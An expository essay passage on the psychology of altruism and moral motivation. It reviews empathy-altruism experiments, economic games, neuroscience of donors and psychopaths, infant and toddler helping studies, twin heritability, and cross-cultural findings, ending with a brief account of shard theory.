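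Batson and Shaw think people work out each other's motives all the time. Their example is Frank, who is plain but well off, and his colleague Suzie, who loves music. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to him, and Frank wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. At lunchtime Suzie gets two concert tickets in the post from her father. She walks straight past Frank to invite John, and Frank concludes that she just wanted to go to the concert. Experimenters can test people's motives for helping in a similar way, by letting them get a selfish benefit without helping and seeing whether they still help.

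### Elaine and the electric shocks

Daniel Batson used this method for decades to test his empathy-altruism hypothesis. By "empathy" he means empathic concern, which is compassion or tenderness for someone in need. He hypothesized that this feeling produces a desire for that person's welfare as an end in itself. He contrasts it with personal distress, which is feeling upset or anxious at what one sees. A distressed person may help only to make the unpleasant sight go away, like the parent who would be just as happy with earplugs.

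In his best-known experiment, from 1981, each participant watched a student called Elaine over what seemed to be closed-circuit television, but she was really an accomplice on videotape. Elaine attempted a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, which she found very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the assistant suggested that the participant might be willing to take her place.

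Batson and his colleagues varied how similar Elaine seemed to participants and how easily they could avoid watching her. Participants had read a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests. It closely matched the answers half of them had given weeks earlier, and was very different from the other half's. Similarity tends to make people feel more concern. The experimenters told some participants that they could leave if they didn't take Elaine's place, and told the rest that if they didn't, they would have to watch her go through eight more trials.

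If concern is just another unpleasant feeling, people who feel it should leave when leaving is easy. If it produces a desire for Elaine's welfare, leaving does not satisfy that desire, because she gets the shocks whether or not anyone is watching.

| | Low concern, easy escape | Low concern, difficult escape | High concern, easy escape | High concern, difficult escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping expected if people only want relief from a bad feeling | Low | High | Low | High |
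| Helping expected if concern is altruistic | Low | High | High | High |
| Participants who agreed to take the shocks | 18% | 64% | 91% | 82% |

These rates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reproduces, fit the altruistic prediction. Only 44 women took part, 11 in each group, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person. The difference between 18% and 91% is eight people, which is hard to explain by chance. Batson's group also found the same pattern in several further experiments.

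They also found that when they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even participants with high concern became less willing to help if they could easily leave. This is compatible with altruism, since someone can really want Elaine to be all right but want even more to avoid pain. But it suggests that any altruistic desire was not very strong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism raises a more serious objection. Batson assumed that leaving would end the bad feeling. But if you walked out on your mother while she was in agony, you would go on thinking about her, and perhaps participants who felt concern for Elaine expected the same. Helping would then be the only way to get relief. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget the person in need, and others that they would remember.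 People with high concern helped even when they expected to forget. The entry now regards altruism as a better explanation of these results than the desire for relief.

### Guilt, sadness and merged selves

People might also help because they worry about what others will think. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation in the Empathic Mediation of Helping*, proposed that possible disapproval is part of why people who feel concern help. Jim Fultz and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from "Janet", a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend. They asked some participants to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively. Then each participant unexpectedly got the chance to spend time with her. For some, the notes and the reply went in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never know they had been asked.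 The others knew that both Janet and the experimenter would learn of a refusal.

Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered an average of 1.71 on the researchers' scale when others would know their decision and 2.44 when nobody would. The objective readers offered 0.67 and 1.29, respectively. If anything, both groups were more generous in secret, whereas a fear of disapproval would have made them less generous.

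Guilt is harder to test, because people know what they chose even when nobody else does. Batson's group reasoned that a good excuse should reduce guilt. In one study, participants deciding whether to give time to a young woman saw that either five or only two of the seven people asked before them had agreed. In another, participants could work on a task that earned them raffle tickets or on one that spared someone else electric shocks. Some were given an excuse to prefer the selfish task. For example, they were told that it used numbers and that most people liked working with numbers better. These excuses made people with low concern less helpful but had no such effect on people with high concern.

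A third study gave participants an even better excuse for not helping. Those who volunteered to take someone else's shocks had to pass a test first, and the experimenters told some of them that most students failed it. Participants could therefore volunteer, avoid the shocks by not trying very hard, and keep a clear conscience. When they thought the test was difficult, people with low concern did worse on it, but people with high concern did better.

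The same group tested whether people help in order to feel good about having helped. People with this motive should be disappointed when the problem is solved without them. But participants with high concern were about as pleased when the other person's shocks were cancelled by chance as when they had prevented the shocks themselves. In a different study, participants named the ink colours of various words while deciding whether to help an orphaned student look after her brother and sister. People are slower to name the colour of a word that relates to what is on their mind. Among participants with high concern, the more helpful ones were slower on words such as "needy" and "loss", but not on words such as "proud" or "guilt".

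Researchers argued longer about the role of sadness. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1987 that concern makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a fake drug and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Those participants helped less, as expected if they only wanted to feel better. But when David Schroeder and colleagues told participants a similar story in 1988, it made little difference to how much people with high concern helped. Batson's group then told participants that they were about to watch something cheering anyway, and people with high concern still helped. Another suggestion was that helpers look forward to sharing the other person's relief. If so, they should be less willing to help when they will never hear how things turned out, but Batson's group found that people with high concern were not.

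Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) proposed, more radically, that helpers may see the other person as part of themselves, in which case they are perhaps only helping themselves. They asked people to describe a relationship by choosing from seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how readily they would use the word "we". These answers predicted helping, and once the researchers took them into account, empathic concern seemed to add nothing to the prediction.

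Feeling close to somebody doesn't make it selfish to help them. The argument that it does confuses being close to somebody with being the same person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the pensioner. But a woman who draws two overlapping circles to show how close she feels to her sister doesn't believe that they are one person.

It is harder to establish what causes people to help. Closeness may be the cause, with concern only accompanying it. Batson's group criticised the methods of the 1997 studies and found a clear role for concern in two studies of their own. *The Effects of Perspective Taking on Motivations for Helping* (2002), subtitled "Still No Evidence for Altruism", then controlled statistically for other motives, and the link between concern and helping disappeared again. Such controls probably cannot settle the question. If closeness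 is part of what makes us concerned about people, removing its effect also removes some of the effect of concern.

By 2011 Batson had tentatively concluded that altruism exists, because he thought he had eliminated the alternatives. Some alternatives remain, however. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, objects that Batson excluded guilt and reward one at a time but never both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people believe in a God who would see their choices even when sealed envelopes hid them from other people. Participants may also have followed a norm, such as "help someone who is suffering in front of you", because they wanted to follow it. That would refute egoism without establishing altruism. Batson himself allows for such motives in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), where he lists caring about a group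 and upholding a principle as goals people may have besides their own good and another individual's.

Most of these experiments were also small, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many small experiments from that period. William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) registered their plans in advance, recruited 680 people online and found clear support for the link between concern and helping, so the link is unlikely to be a fluke. The motive is less certain, because nobody seems to have repeated the whole series of tests against egoism on that scale.

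Altruism is still the more likely explanation. It fits most of these results, whereas egoists need several different selfish motives to explain them. The main exceptions are the fake-drug study and the work from 1997 and 2002 in which concern seemed to add nothing, and there are reasons to doubt each. This evidence is not proof, and it applies only to people who already feel concern for a particular person.

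### Money for strangers

Economists test for generosity more simply, with the dictator game. One person receives money, say $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything. In 2011 Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than 600 versions of the game. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money, and roughly a third gave nothing.

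In most versions of the game, the experimenter can see what each person does, so that 28% isn't the proof of human kindness that people sometimes take it to be. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged the game so that not even the experimenters could link a decision to a person, and nearly two thirds of dictators gave nothing.

John List found in 2007 that giving also depends on what else people are allowed to do. In his basic version, 71% of dictators gave something. When he also allowed them to take a dollar from the other player, the share who gave fell to 35%. When they could take up to $5, only 10% gave anything, and the average dictator took money. Someone who wanted the stranger to have more would presumably still want that when taking was allowed. A more natural explanation is that people want to avoid being mean. They have to give something if giving nothing is the worst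 option, but they can keep their money and still feel fairly decent if they could have taken $5.

In a dictator game run by Jason Dana and colleagues (2006), people decided how to split $10 with a stranger. They could then take $9 instead and leave, and the stranger would never learn that there had been a game. About a third took the $9. This is hard to explain by what they wanted done with the money, because they could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the stranger the remaining dollar. They apparently gave up a dollar so that nobody would expect anything of them. Almost nobody paid to leave when the stranger wasn't going to find out about the game anyway.

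These results are weaker evidence against altruism than they appear, because the recipient in a dictator game is usually another student who is no worse off than the dictator and gives them little reason for concern. In 1996 Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found that, under fully anonymous conditions, people gave about 10% of their money to another student but about 30% to the American Red Cross. List also ran a version in which both players had worked for their money. About two thirds of dictators then neither gave nor took anything, although they could have taken the other player's pay. They seem to have been respecting a norm about who had earned what, rather than acting out of greed or kindness.

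### Kidney donors and psychopaths

Laboratory games involve a few dollars, but a small number of people give a kidney to a stranger, which means major surgery and weeks of recovery. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 similar people who hadn't donated. They focused on the amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that responds to frightened faces and many other things. In the donors, the right amygdala was about 8% larger on average and responded more strongly to fearful faces. Donors with a stronger response were also better at recognising fear.

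In a 2018 study by the same laboratory, 25 donors and 27 others felt painful pressure and also watched a stranger undergo it. Activity in the anterior insula, a brain region, was more similar across the two situations in the donors than in the others, even though the donors didn't describe themselves as unusually empathic. That fits the idea that donors share a stranger's pain to some degree. But the insula is active in many situations that grab people's attention, so similar activity there may not mean a similar feeling.

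Shawn Rhoads and colleagues (2023) surveyed six kinds of unusually altruistic people, including kidney donors, aid workers and people who had carried out heroic rescues. Compared with others, they valued the welfare of distant strangers more and reported less personal distress at other people's troubles. Batson would have predicted this, because distress makes people want to get away. Part of the difference could arise because hospitals turn away anxious donors, though nobody screens heroic rescuers. A larger problem is that researchers study these people only after they have acted. Giving away a kidney might change how a person reacts to suffering, and tests done afterwards can't rule that out.

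People high in psychopathy look in some ways like the opposite of the donors, but this contrast relies on a group of 19 donors and on a finding about psychopathy that often fails to replicate. In 2009 Yaling Yang and colleagues compared 27 psychopathic people with 32 others and found that the psychopathic group's amygdalas were 17% to 19% smaller. This became part of a popular account in which a weak amygdala makes people blind to fear and therefore callous. In 2022 Philip Deming and colleagues reviewed the brain-scanning studies of psychopathy and found that most of them reported no abnormality in the amygdala.

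Two other studies seem to disagree about whether psychopathic people can feel with others when asked to. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed films of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting one another to 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. Brain regions that are active when people experience such things themselves responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked the men to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference went away. That suggests psychopathic people can feel with others but don't usually do so. Jean Decety and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of them high in psychopathy, while they looked at pictures of painful injuries. The highly psychopathic men's brains responded normally when they were asked to imagine that the injury was their own, but abnormally when they were asked to imagine that it was somebody else's. The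 response to somebody else's injury was weaker in those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy.

The tasks were different, so both results could be right. Neither study measured whether the men wanted to do anything about what they saw.

It is also unclear whether a lack of empathy makes psychopaths dangerous. In Boston Review, the psychologist Paul Bloom cites a review by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues in which the standard psychopathy test's items on callousness and lack of empathy predicted violence weakly, and less well than past crimes and poor self-control did. He also cites a pooled analysis in which empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in aggression. Much of that research measures empathy by asking people how empathic they are, which could hide a stronger link. Prinz adds that psychopaths have shallow emotions in general, including fear and sadness, so their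 deficit may be much broader than a lack of empathy.

Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) separated some of these abilities in a study of 96 boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but cared less about how their victims would feel. Autistic boys showed roughly the reverse. That fits Bloom's remark that autistic people, who often have trouble reading others, show no tendency to exploit them and frequently have strong moral codes. If this holds up, decent behaviour depends much more on caring about others than on skill at reading their minds.

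### The case against empathy

Bloom and Prinz go further and argue that empathy is a poor basis for morality. Both use "empathy" to mean affective empathy, the sharing of feelings, and neither objects to kindness.

Their main objection to empathy is that it is biased. In a brain-scanning study that Prinz cites, white and Chinese participants each responded more to the pain of people from their own group. Bloom adds that empathy is insensitive to numbers, because nobody can feel a thousand times as much pain for a thousand people as for one. For example, people can empathise more with one identifiable child harmed by a vaccine than with the many children it protects, who can't be identified in advance.

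Empathy can also wear people out. Bloom describes how the monk Matthieu Ricard, while in a brain scanner, meditated on compassion for people who were suffering and found it warm and pleasant. When he tried to share their pain instead, it soon became unbearable. Ricard is only one person, and a very experienced meditator, but the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues saw something similar in ordinary people. Training in sharing others' suffering made them feel worse, while compassion training made them feel better and behave more generously. Bloom also reports that a sick relative of his preferred doctors who stayed calm when he was anxious.

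Prinz also argues that people don't need empathy to judge right and wrong. If you help a stranger, the stranger feels grateful and you perhaps feel pity, but I feel admiration, which is different from both. If a pickpocket robs a woman who never notices, she has no anger for me to share, but I am still angry with the pickpocket. He thinks people don't need empathy to act either, because guilt, anger and pride can also move them.

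Some of the evidence for bias now looks weaker. Both writers rely on the finding that people give more to a single identified victim than to a large number of victims. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on this in 2023, with about a thousand people, they found no such effect. There is much more support for the finding that people prefer their own group.

In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2017) defend empathy in part. They first point out a tension in Prinz's case against it. Prinz says that empathy hardly motivates people, but also that it drives them to unfair favouritism, which it couldn't do much if it hardly motivated them. Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy is biased when people don't deliberately guide it. But they think empathising means imagining what another person feels, which people can choose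 to do. Someone repelled by a dirty, deformed stranger can reflect that neither feature makes the stranger's pain matter less, and then make an effort to imagine that pain.

A 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues found discouraging results for the effort to imagine other people's feelings. Across many experiments, people told to stay objective about somebody's suffering felt less empathic concern than people given no instructions, but people told to imagine the person's feelings didn't feel significantly more. Concern seems easier to reduce than to increase. However, these experiments usually present one sympathetic person with a sad story, and most people feel concern for such a person anyway. Persson and Savulescu are mainly interested in people who are easy to ignore. Concern for them should have more room to grow, but there is less evidence about whether imagining their feelings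 increases it.

Betzler (2023), in *How the case against empathy overreaches*, makes the different objection that we can't infer what role empathy should have just from facts about how it works. This seems right. Eyesight is also worse at a distance, and we correct for this with glasses and maps.

### Concern and norms

Bloom recommends compassion in place of empathy, and Prinz sees some merit in an alternative he calls concern, which a person can feel even for a drug addict who is blissfully happy. Both are close to what Batson measured under the name of empathy, so much of the disagreement between Batson's admirers and the critics of empathy is about what the word means. The experiments with Elaine and Janet support the kind of caring that the critics want to keep.

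But concern can also be biased. Prinz cites a 1995 experiment by Batson's group as evidence against empathy. Participants heard about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of children who were sicker or had waited longer. Of those who had imagined her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective. The experimenters had set out to raise empathic concern, so the result counts against concern as much as against shared feeling. Persson and Savulescu also think that compassion favours people who are near or familiar.

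Norms are fairer, at least in principle. They can cover people who arouse no feelings in anybody, and a rule about waiting lists doesn't depend on whose story someone happened to hear. The dictator games suggest that norms guide a lot of ordinary behaviour, but it is less clear that people care about norms for their own sake. In 1997 Batson's group let participants assign a pleasant task and a dull task, one to themselves and one to somebody else, and offered them a coin to toss. In one study, ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the pleasant task, which would rarely happen if they had all followed a fair toss. They seem to have wanted to look fair, perhaps even to themselves, without having to be fair. In a later version, people who sat facing a mirror followed the result of the toss. Norms can also require terrible things, as Darwin's bee-people show,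 and somebody who cared only about following them would have no reason to object.

Of shared feeling, concern and norms, shared feeling is probably the least essential. It can alert people to suffering they would have missed, but a failure to share feelings was not the con artist's problem. Concern is the best candidate for what makes people want good things for others for the others' sake, although it is patchy and weakens as helping requires more sacrifice. Norms do much to determine whom people help and when they stop. In the waiting-list experiment, concern gave people a reason to want Sheri to get better, but only a norm of fairness could give them a reason to leave her where she was on the list.

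## How much of human moral motivation is inborn and how much is learned?

People must learn some of what moves them morally, because some of it depends on concepts nobody is born with, such as that of a waiting list. It is less clear whether they also have to learn to feel concern for others. If that concern is mostly inborn, it comes mainly from evolution, and a mind with a different origin would have to get it in some other way. If people mostly learn it, a mind that learned in a similar way from similar experiences might acquire it too.

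An inborn trait is, roughly, one that children develop without having to learn it. It can appear after birth, as adult teeth do. Many abilities are partly inborn and partly learned. For example, children are born ready to learn a language, but which one they learn depends on the people around them.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that kept trying to climb a hill and failing. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up to the top, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it down to the bottom. Given a choice between the two, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer.

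Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, but never at the bottom. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), they argued that babies might just like whichever shape appears with the bouncing. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber's eyes matter because they show where it is trying to go. She found that babies preferred the helper if the climber looked steadily up the hill, but not if its eyes rolled about.

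Later attempts to repeat the original result did not succeed. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, who had detailed advice from Hamlin, found that half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Then 37 laboratories on five continents, including Hamlin's, jointly ran the experiment as ManyBabies 4. They tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 567 gave usable results. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported that about 49% of the babies who saw the climber reached for the helper. Other babies saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object, and about 56% of them reached for the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

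This is strong evidence against the original experiment, though not against every experiment of its kind. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed babies a puppet bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always returned the ball and another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 babies looked longer at the rabbit that returned it. But in a second experiment, where one of the rabbits acted out of character once in five times, only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful one. When the unusual act came first, the researchers found no sign of a preference. Everyone a baby knows behaves inconsistently, so a preference this fragile would be of little use in everyday life.

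A pooled analysis from 2018 found that about two in three babies preferred helpers, but it also found signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* updates that analysis with 181 published and unpublished results from 4,036 children. Woo and colleagues consider the overall preference robust even when unsuccessful studies are included. The preference is probably real in some situations and much weaker than the 2007 study suggested.

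### Five-day-olds and grey balls

Even a six-month-old has had time to learn that helpful people are pleasant to have around, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. The newborns saw two videos side by side, each with two grey balls on a slope. In both, one ball twice moved up a little and slipped back. The other ball then pushed it to the top in one video and to the bottom in the other.

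On average, the newborns looked at the helping for about 46 seconds and at the hindering for about 30, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new babies, the result was again 14 of 18. In a comparison group, the ball on the slope never moved by itself, so nobody was being helped, and only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push.

Five-day-old babies can hardly have learned about helping from experience, so something inborn probably guides where they look. But it may have little to do with helping. When one ball pushes another up the slope, the pushed ball continues in the direction it already seemed to be trying to go, and newborns may simply like movements that match. Geraci and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. All the babies also came from one hospital in Sicily, and the first author changed universities before she could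 repeat the comparison with the motionless ball.

Even a firm preference for helpers would not be moral motivation, because a completely selfish baby would also benefit from staying near people who help. But an inborn habit of watching helpful interactions could give a child a head start in learning about them.

### Toddlers who help for nothing

Slightly older children provide better evidence of a wish to help. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult run into small difficulties in front of 24 toddlers aged 18 months. He dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, or walked into a closed cupboard with his arms full of magazines. He gave no reward or thanks, yet 22 of the 24 children helped at least once. They were much less likely to hand back a peg that he had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't just fetching things.

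*Why help others?* describes a related experiment with toddlers of two and a half. They could pull a lever that gave only themselves a treat or one that also gave a treat to another child. Most chose to benefit both, whether or not the other child had done the same for them, but they didn't have to give anything up to do so.

In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello tested how rewards affect toddlers' willingness to help. Each time a 20-month-old helped, they gave some children a small cube that worked a fun toy, praised others, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when none of the children got anything, those who had earned cubes helped only about half the time. Those who had never got anything helped nearly 90% of the time, and those who had been praised helped almost as often.

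If toddlers help because helping has brought them rewards, the cubes should have made them more eager to help. One explanation for why they didn't is that the cubes turned something the children liked doing into a job. Another is that the children had learned to expect a cube and were disappointed not to get one. With about a dozen children in each group, the experiment is too small to show which explanation is right.

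Robert Hepach and colleagues (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils to study why they help. A two-year-old's pupils widen, a sign of arousal, when somebody needs help. The pupils narrowed about as much when another adult helped as when the child did, and stayed wider when nobody helped. So the children apparently wanted the person to get help, whether from them or from someone else. But they may just have disliked seeing a task left unfinished.

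None of this shows that toddlers' helpfulness is inborn, because an 18-month-old has already had plenty of encouragement. Audun Dahl and colleagues reported in 2017 that encouragement and praise made babies just over a year old help more, though they made less difference to older babies. Sharing something valuable, which requires more sacrifice than picking up a peg, comes later still. In a Swiss study by Ernst Fehr and colleagues (2008), children could keep two sweets or take one and let another child have the other. About 9% of three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds.

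### Learning to share feelings

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in 2018 that people learn affective empathy through ordinary association, the way a dog learns to connect a bell with food. A miserable baby hears herself cry. After this happens many times, the sound of crying can make her miserable even when it comes from somebody else.

Faces are harder, because a baby can't see her own. Heyes points out that adults constantly imitate babies. When a baby smiles, her mother smiles back, so the baby sees a smile while she is feeling happy. When a slamming door startles them both, the baby sees a frightened face while she is frightened. If Heyes is right, children who grew up without such experiences would not share other people's feelings in the usual way.

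Some animal experiments support her. In 1959 Russell Church found that rats were most disturbed by another rat's electric shocks if they had earlier been shocked at the same time as another rat. In 2013 Jeff Sanders and colleagues found that mice that had been shocked before froze when they saw another mouse being shocked, but mice without that experience mostly didn't.

Geraci and colleagues cite studies that are harder for Heyes to explain, in which newborns were more distressed by another newborn's crying than by a recording of their own. If newborns had learned to connect crying with distress by hearing themselves cry, their own crying should upset them at least as much. They may recognise their own voices and have got used to them, but that would need evidence.

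Heyes's theory also doesn't explain why people help each other, because it is about sharing feelings. A child who feels miserable when her brother cries could leave the room, so the theory would need an addition to explain why she gets his blanket instead.

### When somebody else's happiness pays

Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel tested one thing that learning might add in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene they saw a number showing how much they themselves had gained or lost. The character's happy moments predicted gains for some participants, while its unhappy moments predicted gains for others.

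Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, where they no longer gained anything. *How the Brain Learns to Care*, an article by Wachtel from the researchers' university, reports that they also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's happy moments. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it liked. Even when a card it liked would lose them points, they were more likely to pick it, or at least hesitated longer before picking another.

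Different things made the character happy in the new scenes, so participants seem to have attached value to the character's happiness rather than to dogs or one particular smile. This is much like the child whose learned reward model extends to her brother's lost biscuit. A child could also learn to value her father's happiness at home, since he is more likely to share the biscuits when he is cheerful. If she always loses when her brother wins, she may instead learn to enjoy seeing him lose.

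The experiments were very brief, though, and the participants were adults who already understood happiness and had cared about other people for decades. The task may have raised or lowered an existing concern as it applied to one cartoon character. It can't show that an indifferent child would begin to care in this way, or that a child who learned to care about one person would extend that concern to strangers. Comparing the two groups also doesn't show whether gaining from happiness increased empathy or gaining from unhappiness reduced it.

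If a child values her father's happiness because it predicts biscuits, she may ultimately just want biscuits. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a way to test for this in rats. John Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a signal meant sugar water, then put them off the sugar water by making them associate it with feeling sick. The rats still worked a lever to get the signal, even though it brought no sugar water, so they now wanted the signal for itself.

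If people are similar, self-interested learning can produce a motive that is no longer self-interested. A child who learned to want her father to be happy because he then gave her biscuits, and who still wanted it after she lost interest in biscuits, would be a psychological altruist. But learned rewards of this kind usually fade if nothing good follows them, whereas human attachments can last for decades after a person has died. So either something keeps renewing the reward, or attachment involves more than this kind of learning.

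Rigoli adds that people adopt goals by imitation. A boy whose older sister looks after injured birds may come to want the birds to recover, without having gained anything from it himself. But Rigoli counts some social motives as inborn, because very young children help others and seek closeness in every culture researchers have studied.

### What twins can and can't show

Twin studies address the different question of why some people are more caring than others. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in empathy than fraternal twins, genetic differences probably help explain why people differ in empathy.

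Researchers measure how alike twins are with a correlation, which is 1 if twins match perfectly and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. In the simplest method, heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations:

*heritability = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)*

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, so genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in the trait. The environment that twins share accounts for another 20%, which is the part of the identical twins' similarity that genes don't explain. The remaining 40% comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

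In 2020 Lior Abramson and colleagues pooled twin studies of empathy and estimated that affective empathy is about 48% heritable and cognitive empathy about 27%. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) had parents of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins rate how kind and helpful their children were. The results changed a lot with the children's age.

| Share of the differences in children's prosocial behaviour | Age 2 | Age 7 |
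|---|---|---|
| Genetic differences | 32% | 61% |
| Environment the twins share | 47% | 3% |
| Everything else, including errors | 21% | 36% |

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that is due to genetic differences. A figure of 61% for kindness at age seven therefore doesn't mean that 61% of a child's kindness is inborn, or that parents hardly matter. Nearly everyone has ten fingers because of their genes, yet the heritability of finger number is close to zero, since people with fewer have usually lost them in accidents. If everyone were born with the same concern for others, its heritability would be zero too.

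A trait can also be highly heritable without being inborn. The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of wearing earrings at a time when only women did. Whether somebody wore them depended almost entirely on their sex chromosomes, but the practice was cultural. Genes can affect kindness in similarly indirect ways. A baby who smiles a lot may get more smiles back, and so have more of the experiences that Heyes thinks empathy comes from.

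Parents could still have a large effect despite the 3% figure. If almost all of them teach their children to share, for example, that teaching wouldn't make one family different from the next. The figures also rely on parents' ratings, and parents of fraternal twins may exaggerate how different their children are.

A heritability near one half is typical of human traits. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled twin studies of nearly 18,000 traits and found an average of 49%. Twin studies do show that people's genes affect how caring they become, so any theory that treats children as identical at birth is wrong, but these studies don't show how genes have that effect.

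### Sharing money in different societies

If people learn much of their morality, those who grow up in different societies should behave differently. Around 2000, Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists had people in 15 small societies play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

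No society behaved like that. Average offers ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian rainforest and traditionally work mostly within their own families, to about 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation. Some Au and Gnau people in New Guinea refused offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

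People often seem to have treated the game as something familiar. When Jean Ensminger introduced the Orma of Kenya to another game, in which players contribute to a common pot, they called it the "harambee game", after their custom of collecting money for projects such as a school.

A generous offer in the ultimatum game can be selfish, because the other player may refuse a low one. In the dictator game, the other player can't refuse. In a later study of 15 societies, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues found that dictators gave away some of the money in every society, but the average share varied a lot, from about a quarter to a half.

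In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues studied when differences in sharing between societies appear in childhood. They offered children in six societies a choice between sharing food and keeping it all. Young children behaved fairly similarly in all six, and became less willing to share as they approached middle childhood. After that the groups diverged, each becoming more like the adults around it. Children seem to learn the local rules about giving things up for others at around that age. The earlier similarity could be inborn, or could come from experiences that young children everywhere have in common.

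### Children without families

Experiences that nearly all children have are difficult to study, because researchers can't ethically take them away. But in the 1990s and 2000s, many children lived in Romanian institutions with food and shelter but very little attention from any particular adult. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied 136 of them, all under about two and a half years old. They randomly assigned half to foster care that the project set up and paid for. The others continued in ordinary care, although many later left the institutions.

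When the children were nearly 13, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues measured their callous traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings. Those who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than children who had always lived with families. Among boys who had lived in institutions, those who had moved to foster families were less callous than those who hadn't, and this seemed to depend on how well their caregivers responded when the boys were upset. Girls showed no such difference.

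Because the researchers assigned children at random, the difference among the boys is unlikely to come from their genes. But neglect also harms attention, language and intelligence, so a lack of teaching about empathy isn't necessarily the cause. An inborn capacity can also need ordinary experience to develop. Kittens aren't taught to see, but one that spends its first months with an eye covered will see badly with that eye.

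Many neglected children also do better than one might expect. In a study of children adopted from Romania into British families, those who had spent less than six months in institutions did about as well as other adopted children. Of those who had spent longer there, many had lasting problems getting on with people, but about a fifth had no significant problems at any age.

### Crude rewards and learned values

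Children seem to start with some social tendencies, and experience does much to shape how these develop. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a bolder account in 2022, called shard theory. They developed it to think about AI systems, but it is mainly a claim about human brains. They think the genome provides some crude reward signals and a powerful ability to learn, and that people's values grow out of these. On this view, no gene contains instructions for caring about justice or one's sister.

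Turner and Pope give the example of a baby who likes juice. She learns to reach for the cup much as the child in the kitchen learned to reach for the biscuit tin. After enough juice, she has a learned tendency that becomes active when juice is nearby. They call this tendency a shard. As her world model improves, the shard can influence more complicated plans, such as asking to visit her grandmother, who always has juice.

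Concern for others could begin in a similar way. Suppose a girl pats her crying brother, he stops crying and smiles, and her mother hugs her. If smiles and hugs are inborn rewards, they strengthen whatever made her pat him. Years later she may want him to be well, without thinking about hugs. According to shard theory, rewards shape what people want, but people usually aren't trying to get the rewards themselves.

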